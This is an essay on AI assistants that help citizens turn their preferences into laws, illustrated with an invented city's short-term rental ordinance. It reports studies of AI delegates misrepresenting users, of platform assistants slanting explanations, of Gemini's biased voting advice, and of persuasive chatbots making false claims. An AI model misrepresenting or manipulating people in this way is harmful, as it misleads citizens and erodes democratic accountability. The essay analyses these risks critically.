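# Using AI assistance to carry individual preferences into collective laws and rules

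## How a preference becomes a rule, and where AI could help

AI assistance for law-making is software that helps with the work of turning people's views into the rules they live under. Researchers have proposed systems that explain a bill to a citizen, interview her about it, predict her answers to questions she hasn't been asked, speak or vote for her when she is away, and help turn a group's agreements into legal text. An assistant is any AI system that works for one citizen in a collective decision. A preference is what a person wants a law or rule to do, including how she ranks the options and how much she cares.

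Citizens already rely on intermediaries for most of this process. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes how elected representatives, parties and other institutions collect, interpret and aggregate preferences. It argues that technologies from the printing press to the internet have repeatedly reshaped their role. Software could now do part of this work for each person separately.

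### A city with a rental problem

This section illustrates the steps with an invented city. It has 1,000 residents, all entitled to vote, and a council of seven that passes rules by majority. Visitors have begun to rent flats and spare rooms by the night, and the city has no rule about it. The council must decide whether an owner needs a licence to let a home for short stays, and how many nights a year a licence should allow. Zero nights would amount to a ban, and 365 would mean no limit.

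A retired couple lets a spare room to visitors to cover the heating bill. Another owner lets all six of their flats to visitors. Ines, a tenant who works evenings, thinks the visitors are pushing up rents. She wants licences and a limit of 60 nights, and she cares much more about having licences than about the exact number of nights.

### Six links from a person to a law

Political scientists have long described the route from citizens to policy as a chain. Powell (2004), in *The Quality of Democracy*, traced it from preferences through electoral choices and the selection of policymakers to policymaking, and argued that every stage can be subverted, for example by control over information or bait-and-switch campaigning. Powell's chain runs through elections, but following one rule from start to finish requires a finer division into six links. A person forms a view and states it. Someone represents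 that view when that person is absent. A procedure combines it with other people's views. Someone writes the result as legal text, and an institution enacts the text.

Losses compound along the chain. Suppose each of the six links passes Ines's view on intact nine times in ten, and that failures are independent. Her view then survives all six 0.9⁶ of the time, or 53%. An assistant that made one link perfect would raise that only to 59%. Real failures are probably not independent, since a person with little spare time is likely to lose out at several links.

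Time is the main constraint on forming a view. The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* (2025) counts 1,976 pages of new US federal law for the year, which would take about 66 hours to read at two minutes a page. A single defence act filled 1,259 of those pages and contained 40 other bills, including one on police first-aid kits. According to the article, many pages matter little, while two pages that cut foreign aid had very large consequences. Nobody needs to read all of it, but it is hard for a citizen to know which pages matter.

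Americans also say they pay less attention to the news than they did. In August 2025, 36% of US adults said they followed the news all or most of the time, down from 51% in 2016 (Forman-Katz, 2025, *Americans are following the news less closely than they used to*). Among adults under 30, the share was 15%. These figures are self-reported, and Forman-Katz notes that following the news less closely does not necessarily mean getting less of it, because many people come across political news without looking for it.

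People usually state their views by voting, but a vote conveys very little about them because candidates offer bundles of policies. In the data Gudiño-Rosero used from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the programmes of the two main candidates yielded 67 separate policies. There are about 150 billion billion ways to answer yes or no to all 67, but the run-off ballot offered only two candidates.

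Bundling spares voters the effort of judging every policy, but it can also produce a council that takes the minority position on every issue. Suppose two slates, Harbour and Hill, compete for all seven council seats in the rental city. Hill promises to license rentals and Harbour promises not to, and they also differ over parking fees and library hours. Each resident votes for the slate she agrees with on more issues.

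| Residents | Rentals | Parking | Library | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Harbour | Harbour | Hill | Harbour |
| 200 | Harbour | Hill | Harbour | Harbour |
| 200 | Hill | Harbour | Harbour | Harbour |
| 400 | Hill | Hill | Hill | Hill |

Harbour wins by 600 votes to 400, yet on each issue taken alone, 600 residents side with Hill. The city now has a council that opposes licences although three in five residents want them. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. A poll on the single issue would avoid it, but polls lose information too. If a pollster asks Ines whether she supports a limit of 90 nights, she may well say yes because 90 is better than no limit, and the poll would not record that she wants 60.

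Many people state no preference at all. Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026), quoting the Washington Post, puts turnout in the November 2026 midterm elections at 49% of eligible Americans, the second-highest midterm peak in more than a century. CIRCLE's *Youth Voter Turnout Second-Highest for a Midterm Election in Last 30 Years* (2026) gives an early estimate of 27%, plus or minus two points, for people aged 18 to 29.

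Public meetings draw a far smaller and less representative group. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2018), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, collected the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns from 2015 to 2017 and recorded who spoke about new housing. They matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file. These speakers were almost eight years older on average than other voters, and 43% were women, compared with 51% of other voters. In Arlington, the only town where they checked homeownership, tenants made up 39% of the population but 22% of the 85 speakers. Across all the cities and towns, 63% of comments opposed the proposed housing and about 15% supported it. But in 2010, 56% of voters in these places voted to keep a state law that promotes affordable housing.

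That gap probably overstates how far the speakers' opinions differ from their neighbours', because part of it comes from the question being asked. A person can favour affordable housing in general and still object to a particular building next door, and Einstein and colleagues argue that many do. The skew in age and home ownership does not have that problem, and it matters for the rental city, where Ines is at work during the weekday evening hearing. Some people with a stake cannot take part even in principle. Cuttner, Hubert and Montagnes point to prospective residents, who are affected by a housing decision but not represented by the people at the meeting.

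Between elections, officials rely largely on their own impressions to combine people's views. In a 2026 journal exchange on policy and public opinion, Scudder and Grillos cite evidence that legislative staff systematically misjudge what constituents think, especially when business groups regularly supply them with information. Written comments also have to be condensed, and Beth Simone Noveck argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 essay for Reboot Democracy, that every summary of public input determines which views an institution sees. If a clerk reduces 300 letters to "residents are divided over rentals", the council won't learn from the summary that a hundred of them proposed the same 60-night limit.

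Legal drafting can unintentionally undo an agreement. Say the residents agree on a limit of 60 nights. The drafter must specify what the limit covers. If it is per online listing, the owner of six flats can list each flat twice and let it for 120 nights. If it is per owner, he gets 60 nights across all six, which may be far stricter than most residents had in mind.

Most proposals never become law. Using figures from the tracking site GovTrack, the Pennsylvania news site TribLive reported that the US Congress enacted 79 laws in the first fourteen and a half months of its current two-year term. At that pace, members would introduce more than 23,000 proposals by the end of the term and enact about 130. This count understates what Congress passes, because members combine many bills into larger ones. By The Fulcrum's count, 196 bills became law in 2025, compared with 61 by the usual method. But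 combining bills means that legislators, like citizens, vote on bundles. Legislatures also represent people unequally. The same article reports that the senators who voted for a 330-page tax and spending bill in 2025 represented 44% of the country's population.

### Where language models come in

Most of the proposals depend on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and then usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The proposals use these models to restate long documents in plain words, hold conversations, draw on what a particular person has said about herself, and write drafts. A model can give a fluent answer that is wrong, and it can attribute a view to Ines that she does not hold, using words that sound just like hers.

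Efforts to bring the public into law-making predate language models. *AI-Voyager* (2026) lists Regulation Room, which helped non-experts comment on proposed US federal rules; a Finnish project that gathered public input for a law on off-road traffic; and Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that maps groups of opinion to find where they agree. Language models make it easier to help each participant individually. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) sets out thirteen civic uses of AI, from comparing candidates' programmes to understanding and drafting bills, and five roles for it: moderating, translating, summarising, helping people write, and facilitating debate. A chapter by Talmon and colleagues in the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers three further uses: elicitation (finding out a person's preferences by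 questions, comparisons or interview), passing one's vote to a delegate, and designing the voting rule.

Proposals also differ in whom the AI serves and how much it does. A delegate is an assistant that speaks, ranks options or votes for its user while she is absent. Some versions of "augmented democracy", an idea Hidalgo introduced in 2018, would give every citizen a delegate. A digital twin is a model of one person's views that predicts answers she has not given. A mediator works for a group and drafts statements that all its members might accept.

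AI provides less help towards the end of the process. Reber's example of AI support for drafting legislation is a platform where citizens help identify a bill's key issues, which leaves nearly all of the drafting to someone else. *AI-Voyager* goes further and takes a user from reading a specific version of a bill to publishing a proposed revision, but no legislature is obliged to look at it. Reber judges that the potential of language models in citizen participation remains largely unrealised.

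### What "reliably reflected in law" would require

A law can match public opinion by luck. If the council chose 60 nights because a hotel owner lobbied for it, Ines would get the number she wanted without having had any influence. A law reliably reflects residents' preferences only if the council would have passed a different rule had they wanted one. That requires five things.

The first is fidelity for each person, meaning that what an assistant says or does in her name closely matches what she would say or do herself. Accurate totals are not enough. If assistants misreport 100 supporters of licences as opponents and 100 opponents as supporters, the totals are still correct, but 200 people's views are reversed.

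The city then needs a fair rule for combining the views, which it states in advance and applies to everyone alike. People disagree about which rules are fair, and the choice of rule can change the winner.

Third, the legal text must have the effect people agreed on. Residents can check this before the council votes by applying the draft to specific cases, such as the owner with six flats and twelve listings.

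An institution also has to act on the result, or at least explain publicly why it will not. Noveck warns in Reboot Democracy that asking people for their views and then doing nothing risks making them cynical.

Finally, both residents and the city need a way to detect failure. Ines should be able to see what her assistant said for her, correct it, and find out whether it counted. The city should be able to compare the finished ordinance with what residents say they want when asked independently. That comparison measures congruence, or how closely a law matches the preferences of the people it governs. Matsusaka (2025) reports earlier findings that, under present systems, specific policies match the majority's preference only about half the time.

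Noveck's standards for AI-assisted listening overlap with most of these. She asks for fidelity, a process that preserves disagreement, a way to trace results back to the evidence, a right to contest the result, and a clear connection to decisions. Her subject is how governments hear people, so her standards do not cover whether the eventual law is well drafted.

Satisfaction surveys would be a poor substitute for any of this. Scudder and Grillos cite experimental evidence that Americans respond as favourably to being heard by their elected officials as to getting the policy they want. An assistant that makes people feel heard could therefore leave them satisfied with a process that had no effect on the law.

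### Preferences and good law

A law can meet all five requirements and still be bad. Ines wants a limit on nights because she expects it to lower rents. If rents depend mostly on the shortage of flats in the city, her rent will keep rising even if the council passes exactly the rule she asked for. She might also have changed her mind if she had heard from the retired couple. Scudder and Grillos treat such changes as a healthy part of democratic discussion, in which people come to consider other people's needs. An assistant that never let her revise her first answer would keep representing an opinion she no longer held.

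Justice raises a harder problem. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 residents want to bar tenants from voting on housing. Perfectly faithful assistants would convey that demand to the council accurately. Scudder and Grillos argue that stripping a minority of its political rights would violate democracy even with near-unanimous support, and they conclude that perfect responsiveness to opinion is not a proper goal. One reason is that majority rule depends on those rights. People who lose one vote accept the result partly because they can try to win the next, but tenants without a vote could never reverse the decision. Another reason is that a majority can impose burdens on others without sharing them.

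Theories of democracy can accommodate both ideas. Reber draws on Varieties of Democracy, an international project that rates political systems. It distinguishes a majoritarian principle, under which the will of the majority governs, from a liberal principle, which protects individuals against an unrestricted majority. Reber considers the liberal freedoms a precondition for democratic participation.

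None of this settles which claims are rights. The owner of six flats may argue that any limit on nights violates his property rights, and Ines may answer that it is ordinary regulation, like a fire code. A court can decide between them by interpreting the law, but even an accurate count of how many residents agree with each of them would not resolve the question.

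## Deciding what the assistant may do for the citizen

Before an assistant can act for Ines, she has to decide how much authority to give it. It could do as little as tell her that the council is about to discuss rentals, or as much as vote on the ordinance while she is at work. The table lists seven roles, each giving the assistant more authority than the one above it.

| Role | What the assistant does about rentals | What Ines still does |
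|---|---|---|
| Alert | Tells her the date of the hearing | Reads the draft, forms a view, speaks and votes |
| Explain | Restates the draft in plain words and answers her questions | Forms a view, speaks and votes |
| Draft | Turns her notes into a comment to the council | Checks and sends the comment, votes |
| Recommend | Suggests how to vote, with reasons | Accepts or rejects the suggestion |
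| Answer when confident | Fills in a council survey where her view is clear, and asks her about the rest | Answers the questions it asks her |
| Deliberate | Argues for her in a discussion and may agree to a compromise | Gives instructions beforehand and judges the outcome |
| Cast a binding vote | Votes on the final text | Reviews the vote afterwards, if she wants to |

An assistant can influence whether a citizen is heard even if it has no authority to act for her. If an assistant that only sends alerts overlooks the rental hearing, Ines loses her say as completely as if a delegate had voted the wrong way, and she may never find out. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) similarly argues that when agents act for people online, users often cannot see the choices that matter most, such as which options the agent left out.

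If the assistant answers only when confident, the level of confidence required determines how much work it saves and how many mistakes it makes. Suppose the city asks residents 200 questions a year and each takes Ines five minutes. An assistant that answers the 170 easiest leaves her two and a half hours of work, but if it is right 95% of the time, it misstates her view on eight or nine questions. An assistant that answers only the easiest 100, with 99% accuracy, makes one mistake but leaves her more than eight hours of work. Either setting is useful only if the assistant can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites evidence that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they have the facts wrong.

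### Where the main proposals stand

In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) would allow only the uses near the top of the table. They want AI to help citizens find information, put their positions into words and understand one another. They also want it to offer several options, because a single recommendation could anchor people's judgement. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) would keep language models well away from formal decisions but welcome them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. On that view, Ines's assistant could brief her before the hearing, but the council should not count its answers as hers.

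*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay mainly about what judges and AI developers can learn from each other, considers two roles for an assistant. In the more ambitious one, agents that know their users' preferences attend local government proceedings for people who lack the time, and perhaps later state and federal ones. In the other, the assistant only notifies people when lawmakers take up something that matters to them. Caputo expects substantial benefits even from notification, and doubts that people would want AI to replace them entirely. Notification also requires much less of the software, because an assistant can alert Ines if it knows that she cares about rents, even if it doesn't know what she thinks should be done about them.

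*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders' book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes nearly the full range of what an assistant might do for a citizen. The proxy starts by advising its user on donations, candidates and ballot measures. It then answers for her where her record makes her position clear, and asks her where it does not. More speculatively, people could authorise proxies to vote, and millions of proxies could form a legislature that debates and passes laws, consulting their owners on the issues those owners care about most. Schneier and Sanders even suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations. But for now they recommend only that AI increase people's own engagement, and they accept that society may let it help only with deliberation and consensus.

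In the 2018 TED talk that introduced augmented democracy, Hidalgo proposed automating politicians. Each citizen would train a software agent on data such as reading habits or psychological tests and choose its prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. This would create a senate with as many senators as citizens. Citizens could leave their agents on autopilot, have them ask before every decision, or choose something in between.

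Hidalgo is more guarded in *Augmented Democracy*, a later set of answers to common questions. The experiments would be unofficial and non-binding. Digital twins would predict how their users would vote on bills pending in the national legislature, and users could correct wrong predictions or withdraw their data at any time. Hidalgo writes that the aim is "never to offload the democratic process to a senate of digital twins". Hidalgo describes the design as a dial. If every twin copied the vote of its user's elected representative, the system would reproduce today's democracy, and turning the dial would pass more decisions to citizens and their twins.

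*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes delegating the most to the assistant. Every citizen would have an agent that votes on every bill, with as much freedom as its owner allows. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who brings expertise but works for the client. The proposal assumes that developers have already solved the problems of error, bias and security, so it offers little help to someone deciding whether to trust an agent now.

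### Whom the assistant works for

Even an assistant with a modest role can serve someone else's interests. Suppose Ines gets her assistant free from the company that lists the city's short-term rentals. It only explains the ordinance, but it could emphasize lost tourist income and say little about rents.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents, which companies control and run in their own interest, from agent advocates, which users control. The paper is mainly about online commerce, search and social media, but the distinction applies equally to politics. An advocate represents one party, as a lawyer does, whereas today's platforms mediate between several parties and take a cut. Ines's advocate could run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. To make such advocates possible, the paper calls for public access to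 computing power and capable models, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

Hidalgo proposes a similar system, modelled on email. People would keep their data in personal stores, and no single company would control all of it. But decentralised systems are much harder to update.

User control would not guarantee loyalty. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a company that begins by serving users may later find it more profitable to stop. People may also prefer a platform's agent for convenience. That worry seems especially serious here, since residents with the least time are likely to use whichever assistant comes with their phone.

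### The case for handing work over

Hidalgo mainly argues that citizens lack attention and that more ways to communicate will not help. Websites for direct participation already exist, but few people use them. According to Hidalgo, Decide Madrid let residents decide on about €30 million of public investment in one round, yet in a city of millions only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual, where people answer simple questions about Senate bills, gets only a few thousand votes per bill. These figures fit Hidalgo's explanation but do not prove it. People may also stay away because they doubt their votes will change anything, and a delegate would not remove that doubt.

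Delegation might also make participation more equal. Schneier and Sanders point out that less affluent people often vote less, and argue that equal access to a proxy could give everyone a more equal say. Ines's assistant could attend the weekday hearing as easily as the owner of six flats. But if the owner can pay for a better assistant, differences in software may replace differences in free time as a source of inequality.

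Finally, delegates could let voters make finer choices. Gudiño-Rosero argues that party bundles now save voters effort, and that if software did this instead, people could choose policies separately. Schneier and Sanders add that most ballot measures allow only yes or no, so a popular idea can fail because of its wording and then wait years for another vote. Ines's proxy could instead report that she prefers 60 nights, would accept 90 with licences, and opposes any limit without them. It would need very detailed information about her views to do so, and she may never have thought about 90 nights with licences until someone asked.

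### Preferences and skills that come from taking part

Schneier and Sanders raise this problem themselves, drawing on Aristotle's view of democracy as a form of self-realisation. People develop their political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than holding finished ones that software could discover. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies of organised deliberation in which participants learned facts, revised their positions and became more willing to accept outcomes they had not wanted. People who send a delegate may miss much of this. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 746 people, in which participants changed their views slightly more when they joined a discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them.

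The main reply is that most people would not have deliberated anyway. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues, which is at most a fifth of the rental city and a tiny share of any country. Without a delegate, everyone else would often say nothing. This is a good defense of an assistant that reports back. Ines gets part of what a meeting would have given her if her assistant tells her about the retired couple's heating bill and asks whether it changes her mind, but she gets none of it if the assistant just votes.

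Civic skills may also fade with disuse. Enríquez and colleagues warn that people who let language models form their opinions may develop less coherent preferences and become less able to reason independently. That would weaken the main safeguard on delegates, because someone who no longer follows politics cannot easily tell when her delegate has misjudged what she wants.

Schneier and Sanders reply that losing some skills is acceptable, just as few people now know how to drive a horse and buggy, and that citizens already leave most of government to institutions they barely understand. But they do not think this justifies letting AI pass all the laws. Hidalgo hopes that taking part in more decisions will make people more aware of them, and argues that people can't learn to make policy without trying it and taking responsibility. His argument supports an assistant that keeps asking the citizen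 more than one that acts on its own. No community has used AI political delegates long enough to show how much skill people would lose, so the size of this risk is a guess.

### Consent to decisions nobody read

Suppose Ines's delegate approves a 40-page ordinance that she never opens, and one clause lets inspectors enter any rented home, including hers, without notice. She authorised the delegate, but it would be odd to say she agreed to the inspections.

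Defenders of delegation can answer that elections work the same way. Schneier and Sanders observe that everyone in a complex society has spent a lifetime leaving important decisions to "a faceless machine". Voters consent to a procedure, and few read what it produces. A delegate that Ines can correct or dismiss any day arguably gives her more control than a councillor she shares with 999 other people.

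However, a councillor usually votes in public. Opponents and reporters can read page 31 and make her defend it, but nobody questions a private delegate. *Habermolt* (2026), a study of a platform where AI representatives deliberate for their users, warns that agents could misrepresent people and distort the result while making participation look broad. It adds that the people affected might not notice. Lazar and Manuali object for a different reason. They think parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them would lose something even if the results were the same.

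A delegate could make Ines's consent more meaningful by showing her, a week before the vote, how it intends to vote and which clauses affect her home. She might ignore the message, but she would have a real chance to object.

### Who answers for a delegate's vote

If the ordinance turns out badly, residents can vote out the councillors who passed it, but they cannot vote out 1,000 delegates. Ordinary voters aren't accountable for their ballots either, but they elect lawmakers who are accountable for the laws they pass. If delegates pass the laws, nobody is accountable for them. Lavi acknowledges that people may choose capriciously when they aren't responsible for the consequences. Lavi's proposed constitutional limits and separate procedures for decisions of different importance would limit the damage, but still wouldn't make anyone accountable for it.

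Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that link each agent to a person or company accountable for its actions. This would help with fraud or faulty software, but it fits badly with a secret ballot. If Ines can look up how her delegate voted, her landlord can demand to see the record. Lavi replies that banks and armies protect digital secrets, that people now care less about political privacy, and that they would have less to fear if power were widely shared. These replies don't address private pressure. A tenant who talks freely about politics online may still need to hide a vote against her landlord's business.

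Responsibility becomes harder to trace when assistants pass work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread from one agent to the next if each follows its instructions without questioning them. One agent might summarise the ordinance for Ines's assistant and another might compare it with her views. After a wrong vote, she could struggle to find out which of them had failed.

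Delegation can also concentrate power. In liquid democracy, people either vote directly or pass their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and groups did worse than when everyone voted. It warns that a single capable AI agent could collect many people's votes.

The poor results may arise because voters who defer to the same expert all share that expert's errors, whereas independent errors tend to cancel out. If eleven voters each independently have a 60% chance of being right about a question of fact, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If all eleven defer to one expert who is right 70% of the time, they do worse. Personal delegates could have the same problem even though each serves one person, because 1,000 assistants running on the same model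 may all misread an ordinance in the same way.

### Choosing a role

Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that should affect how people delegate it to AI, including how serious a failure would be, whether someone can undo it, how easily someone can check the result, how uncertain the situation is, and how far success is a matter of taste. A simple rule can combine some of these. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant has Ines's view wrong, *L* the harm to her from a wrong action, and *c* the burden of asking her. The assistant should ask whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

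Suppose answering a question takes the citizen five minutes, and she considers a wrong vote on licences as bad as losing ten hours. The assistant should then ask her unless its chance of error is below 1 in 120. If she could cancel a wrong vote within a week, and would catch nine in ten mistakes, the expected loss from an error would fall to one hour and the threshold would rise to 1 in 12. For a vote on library opening hours, if she put the loss at half an hour, the threshold would be 1 in 6 even if she couldn't cancel.

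The rule counts only the downsides for Ines herself. It leaves out the effect on her neighbours and anything she would have learned by thinking about the question, and both are reasons to ask her more often.

The assistant also needs evidence of its error rate. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a proxy guess its user's answers to new questions, real or invented, and then check with her. Thirty correct guesses in a row would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%, which might be good enough for library hours. Showing an error rate below 1 in 120 would take about 360 correct guesses in a row, on questions similar to the one being decided. Few people will answer that many questions about rentals, so on the issues Ines cares about most, it is probably easier to ask her. Answers also become less reliable over time, and Hidalgo raises the possibility of giving stated preferences an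 expiry date.

People should make some decisions themselves, however good the assistant's record is. This matters most for decisions the losers could never reverse, such as taking away tenants' votes.

The city also has to choose a default for residents who never pick a role. Enríquez and colleagues want AI assistance to be optional. If the city instead gave everyone a voting delegate and 700 residents never changed the setting, the votes predicted for them could outnumber the votes of all the residents who had considered the question. If the default were alerts, those 700 would learn about the hearing, and nobody would vote in their names.

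## Helping people form and state their preferences

A resident who hears about the rental hearing still has to work out what she wants from it. An assistant can inform her by finding the draft, explaining what would change for her and answering her questions. It can also ask for her view and write it down. These two jobs conflict because anything the assistant explains may change the view it then records.

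### Five ways to ask

The assistant could ask Ines to rate each option, choose between two at a time, divide a fixed number of points among them, talk freely, or judge concrete cases. The times in the table are rough estimates for the rental question.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Time | Common distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Order and rough intensity | Reasons | 2 minutes | People lean towards agreeing with a statement |
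| Pairwise comparisons | Order | Intensity and reasons | 2 minutes | Some people favour the option they see first |
| Budget allocation | Intensity and trade-offs | Reasons | 4 minutes | People spread points evenly over whatever is on the list |
| Open interview | Reasons and conditions | Easy comparison with other people | 15 minutes | Leading questions |
| Concrete cases | Conditions and exceptions | Intensity | 5 minutes | The choice and order of cases |

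Ratings become much more useful when people also say how important each issue is. After Germany's 2025 election, a national survey asked voters for their positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, each from 1 to 11, and for the importance of each issue, from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use these answers to calculate how badly a party fits a voter:

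mismatch = Σ *w* × |*x* − *z*|

Here *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* is the party's position, *w* is the importance, and the sum runs over all the issues. The same formula works for draft ordinances. Suppose Ines puts strict licensing at 11 with importance 5, and a strict limit on nights at 9 with importance 2. One draft has nearly the licensing she wants but a loose limit (10 and 4). Another has weak licensing but exactly the limit she wants (5 and 9). Both drafts are 6 points away from her without the weights, but the weighted distance is 15 for the first and 30 for the second, so the first fits her much better.

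Ratings are hard to compare between people, because one resident's 4 may mean the same as another's 5. They also don't show which issues matter most to someone who gives every issue a 5.

Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of scales. Limits of 0, 30, 60, 90 and 365 nights make ten pairs, and most people can answer each in a few seconds. The answers can also reveal inconsistent preferences. A resident might prefer a ban to 90 nights, 90 nights to no limit, and no limit to a ban, in which case the assistant should ask more before it records any ranking. However, the comparisons don't measure how strongly people feel, since Ines would choose 60 nights over 90 whether she cared a great deal or hardly at all.

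Budget allocation does show how much she cares, because the points she gives to licences can't go to anything else. Its weakness is that the results depend on how the city divides the list. If the city offers four items and a resident with no strong views spreads 100 points evenly, noise control gets 25. If the city splits noise control into "parties" and "late arrivals", the same resident gives it 40 in total.

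Wording affects every method. "Should the city ban visitors from homes?" and "Should the city keep homes for residents?" could describe the same rule and get different answers. An assistant can ask both versions, some time apart, and vary the order of the options. If Ines's answer changes, she probably has no settled view yet, and the assistant should record her as undecided.

Interviews and concrete cases take longer than a prepared list but can uncover preferences the list leaves out. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposes that a language model run the interview, by asking open questions or inventing borderline cases for the user to judge. When people write their own instructions for software, they have to think of every relevant detail themselves. The paper found that interactive questioning could overcome many of the problems with written instructions and sets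 of examples. The answers can also help predict a person's views on other questions or brief a delegate.

### From "ban them" to a rule with conditions

Viktor lives below a flat that its owner rents to visitors. When his assistant asks what the city should do about short-term rentals, he answers, "Ban them." A pollster would stop there and count him as supporting a limit of zero nights.

The assistant asks what has happened to make him want a ban. He describes suitcases on the stairs at two in the morning and says he no longer knows anyone on the floor above. The assistant asks about a retired couple who let their spare room and are at home when guests stay. "That's different," he says. "They live there." The assistant then asks about a teacher who lets her whole flat for three weeks each summer while she is away. He hesitates, then says he could put up with it if neighbours had a number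 to call at night.

The assistant reads Viktor a summary of his views, in which he opposes letting whole flats, except for a few weeks while the resident is away and someone nearby can deal with complaints, and supports letting spare rooms. Viktor changes "supports" to "doesn't mind", which matters if the city later counts supporters.

Viktor's first answer was sincere. He had been picturing the flat upstairs, and the question gave him no reason to picture anything else. But the assistant's choice of cases also influenced him. If it had started with a spare room that hosts a stag party every weekend, he might have kept to the ban. An assistant could steer people towards fewer restrictions just by picking sympathetic hosts, and every question would still look fair. It should therefore draw cases from both sides and keep them with the answer, so that Viktor or an auditor can see what he was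 reacting to.

### Advice on voting and explanations of proposals

Voting advice applications are websites that compare a user's answers with parties' positions. They mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics. Atkinson and Saproza tested whether a general-purpose chatbot could give the same kind of advice to a wider public. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the positions and priorities of 6,022 German voters on the three survey issues and asked which party each voter should choose. They then compared its advice with that of the formula above, using experts' ratings of where the parties stand.

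Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. Its advice would have given just over half of voters a closer match than the party they voted for, and just over 12% a worse one. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. This is encouraging, but three issues are a small part of why anyone votes for a party, and real users don't express their views as neat numbers.

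Gemini's errors also favored some parties over others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, compared with 19% under the formula, and the left-wing party Die Linke to about 2% rather than 5%. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish why. Anyone can inspect a published formula and object to it, which is much harder with a language model. A safer design might use the model only to turn Ines's words into positions and weights that she can check, and leave the matching to the formula.

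Few people seem to ask AI for voting advice so far. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Practical help is far more common. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), looking for information, writing and working through documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages.

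There is some evidence that people learn from these conversations. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot for voting advice, and its users gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they understood the political landscape better. The odds of reporting a larger gain were about twice as high for people without a degree as for people with an advanced degree. These ratings are self-reports, and people can feel better informed without knowing more. A study by Luettgau and colleagues examined political knowledge itself and found that conversational AI raised it as effectively as people's own internet searches. That supports using an assistant for convenience, but a search engine may serve a motivated citizen just as well.

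There is less evidence on tools that explain a particular bill or ballot measure. General models can be out of date, and Atkinson and Saproza cite research in which such models struggled to place German parties correctly. An assistant given the text of the ordinance should do better, but it can still misread a definition. The city could test this cheaply by asking residents who used the assistant, and others who read the draft, how many nights the ordinance would allow the owner of six flats to rent them out. It could then compare both groups' answers with the city lawyer's.

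### How far a chatbot can move people

A conversation that explains an ordinance can also push someone towards a position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The average persuasive condition moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A model combining every persuasive technique was estimated to move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

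The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to use stories or moral appeals, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. This small effect is mildly reassuring for personal assistants, but the models in these experiments knew only a few facts about each person, and an assistant may have years of someone's messages.

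Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were false or misleading. These claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. Apparently, a model pushed to produce more claims runs out of good ones. This makes the problem harder to spot, because a persuasive chat can look much like an informative one.

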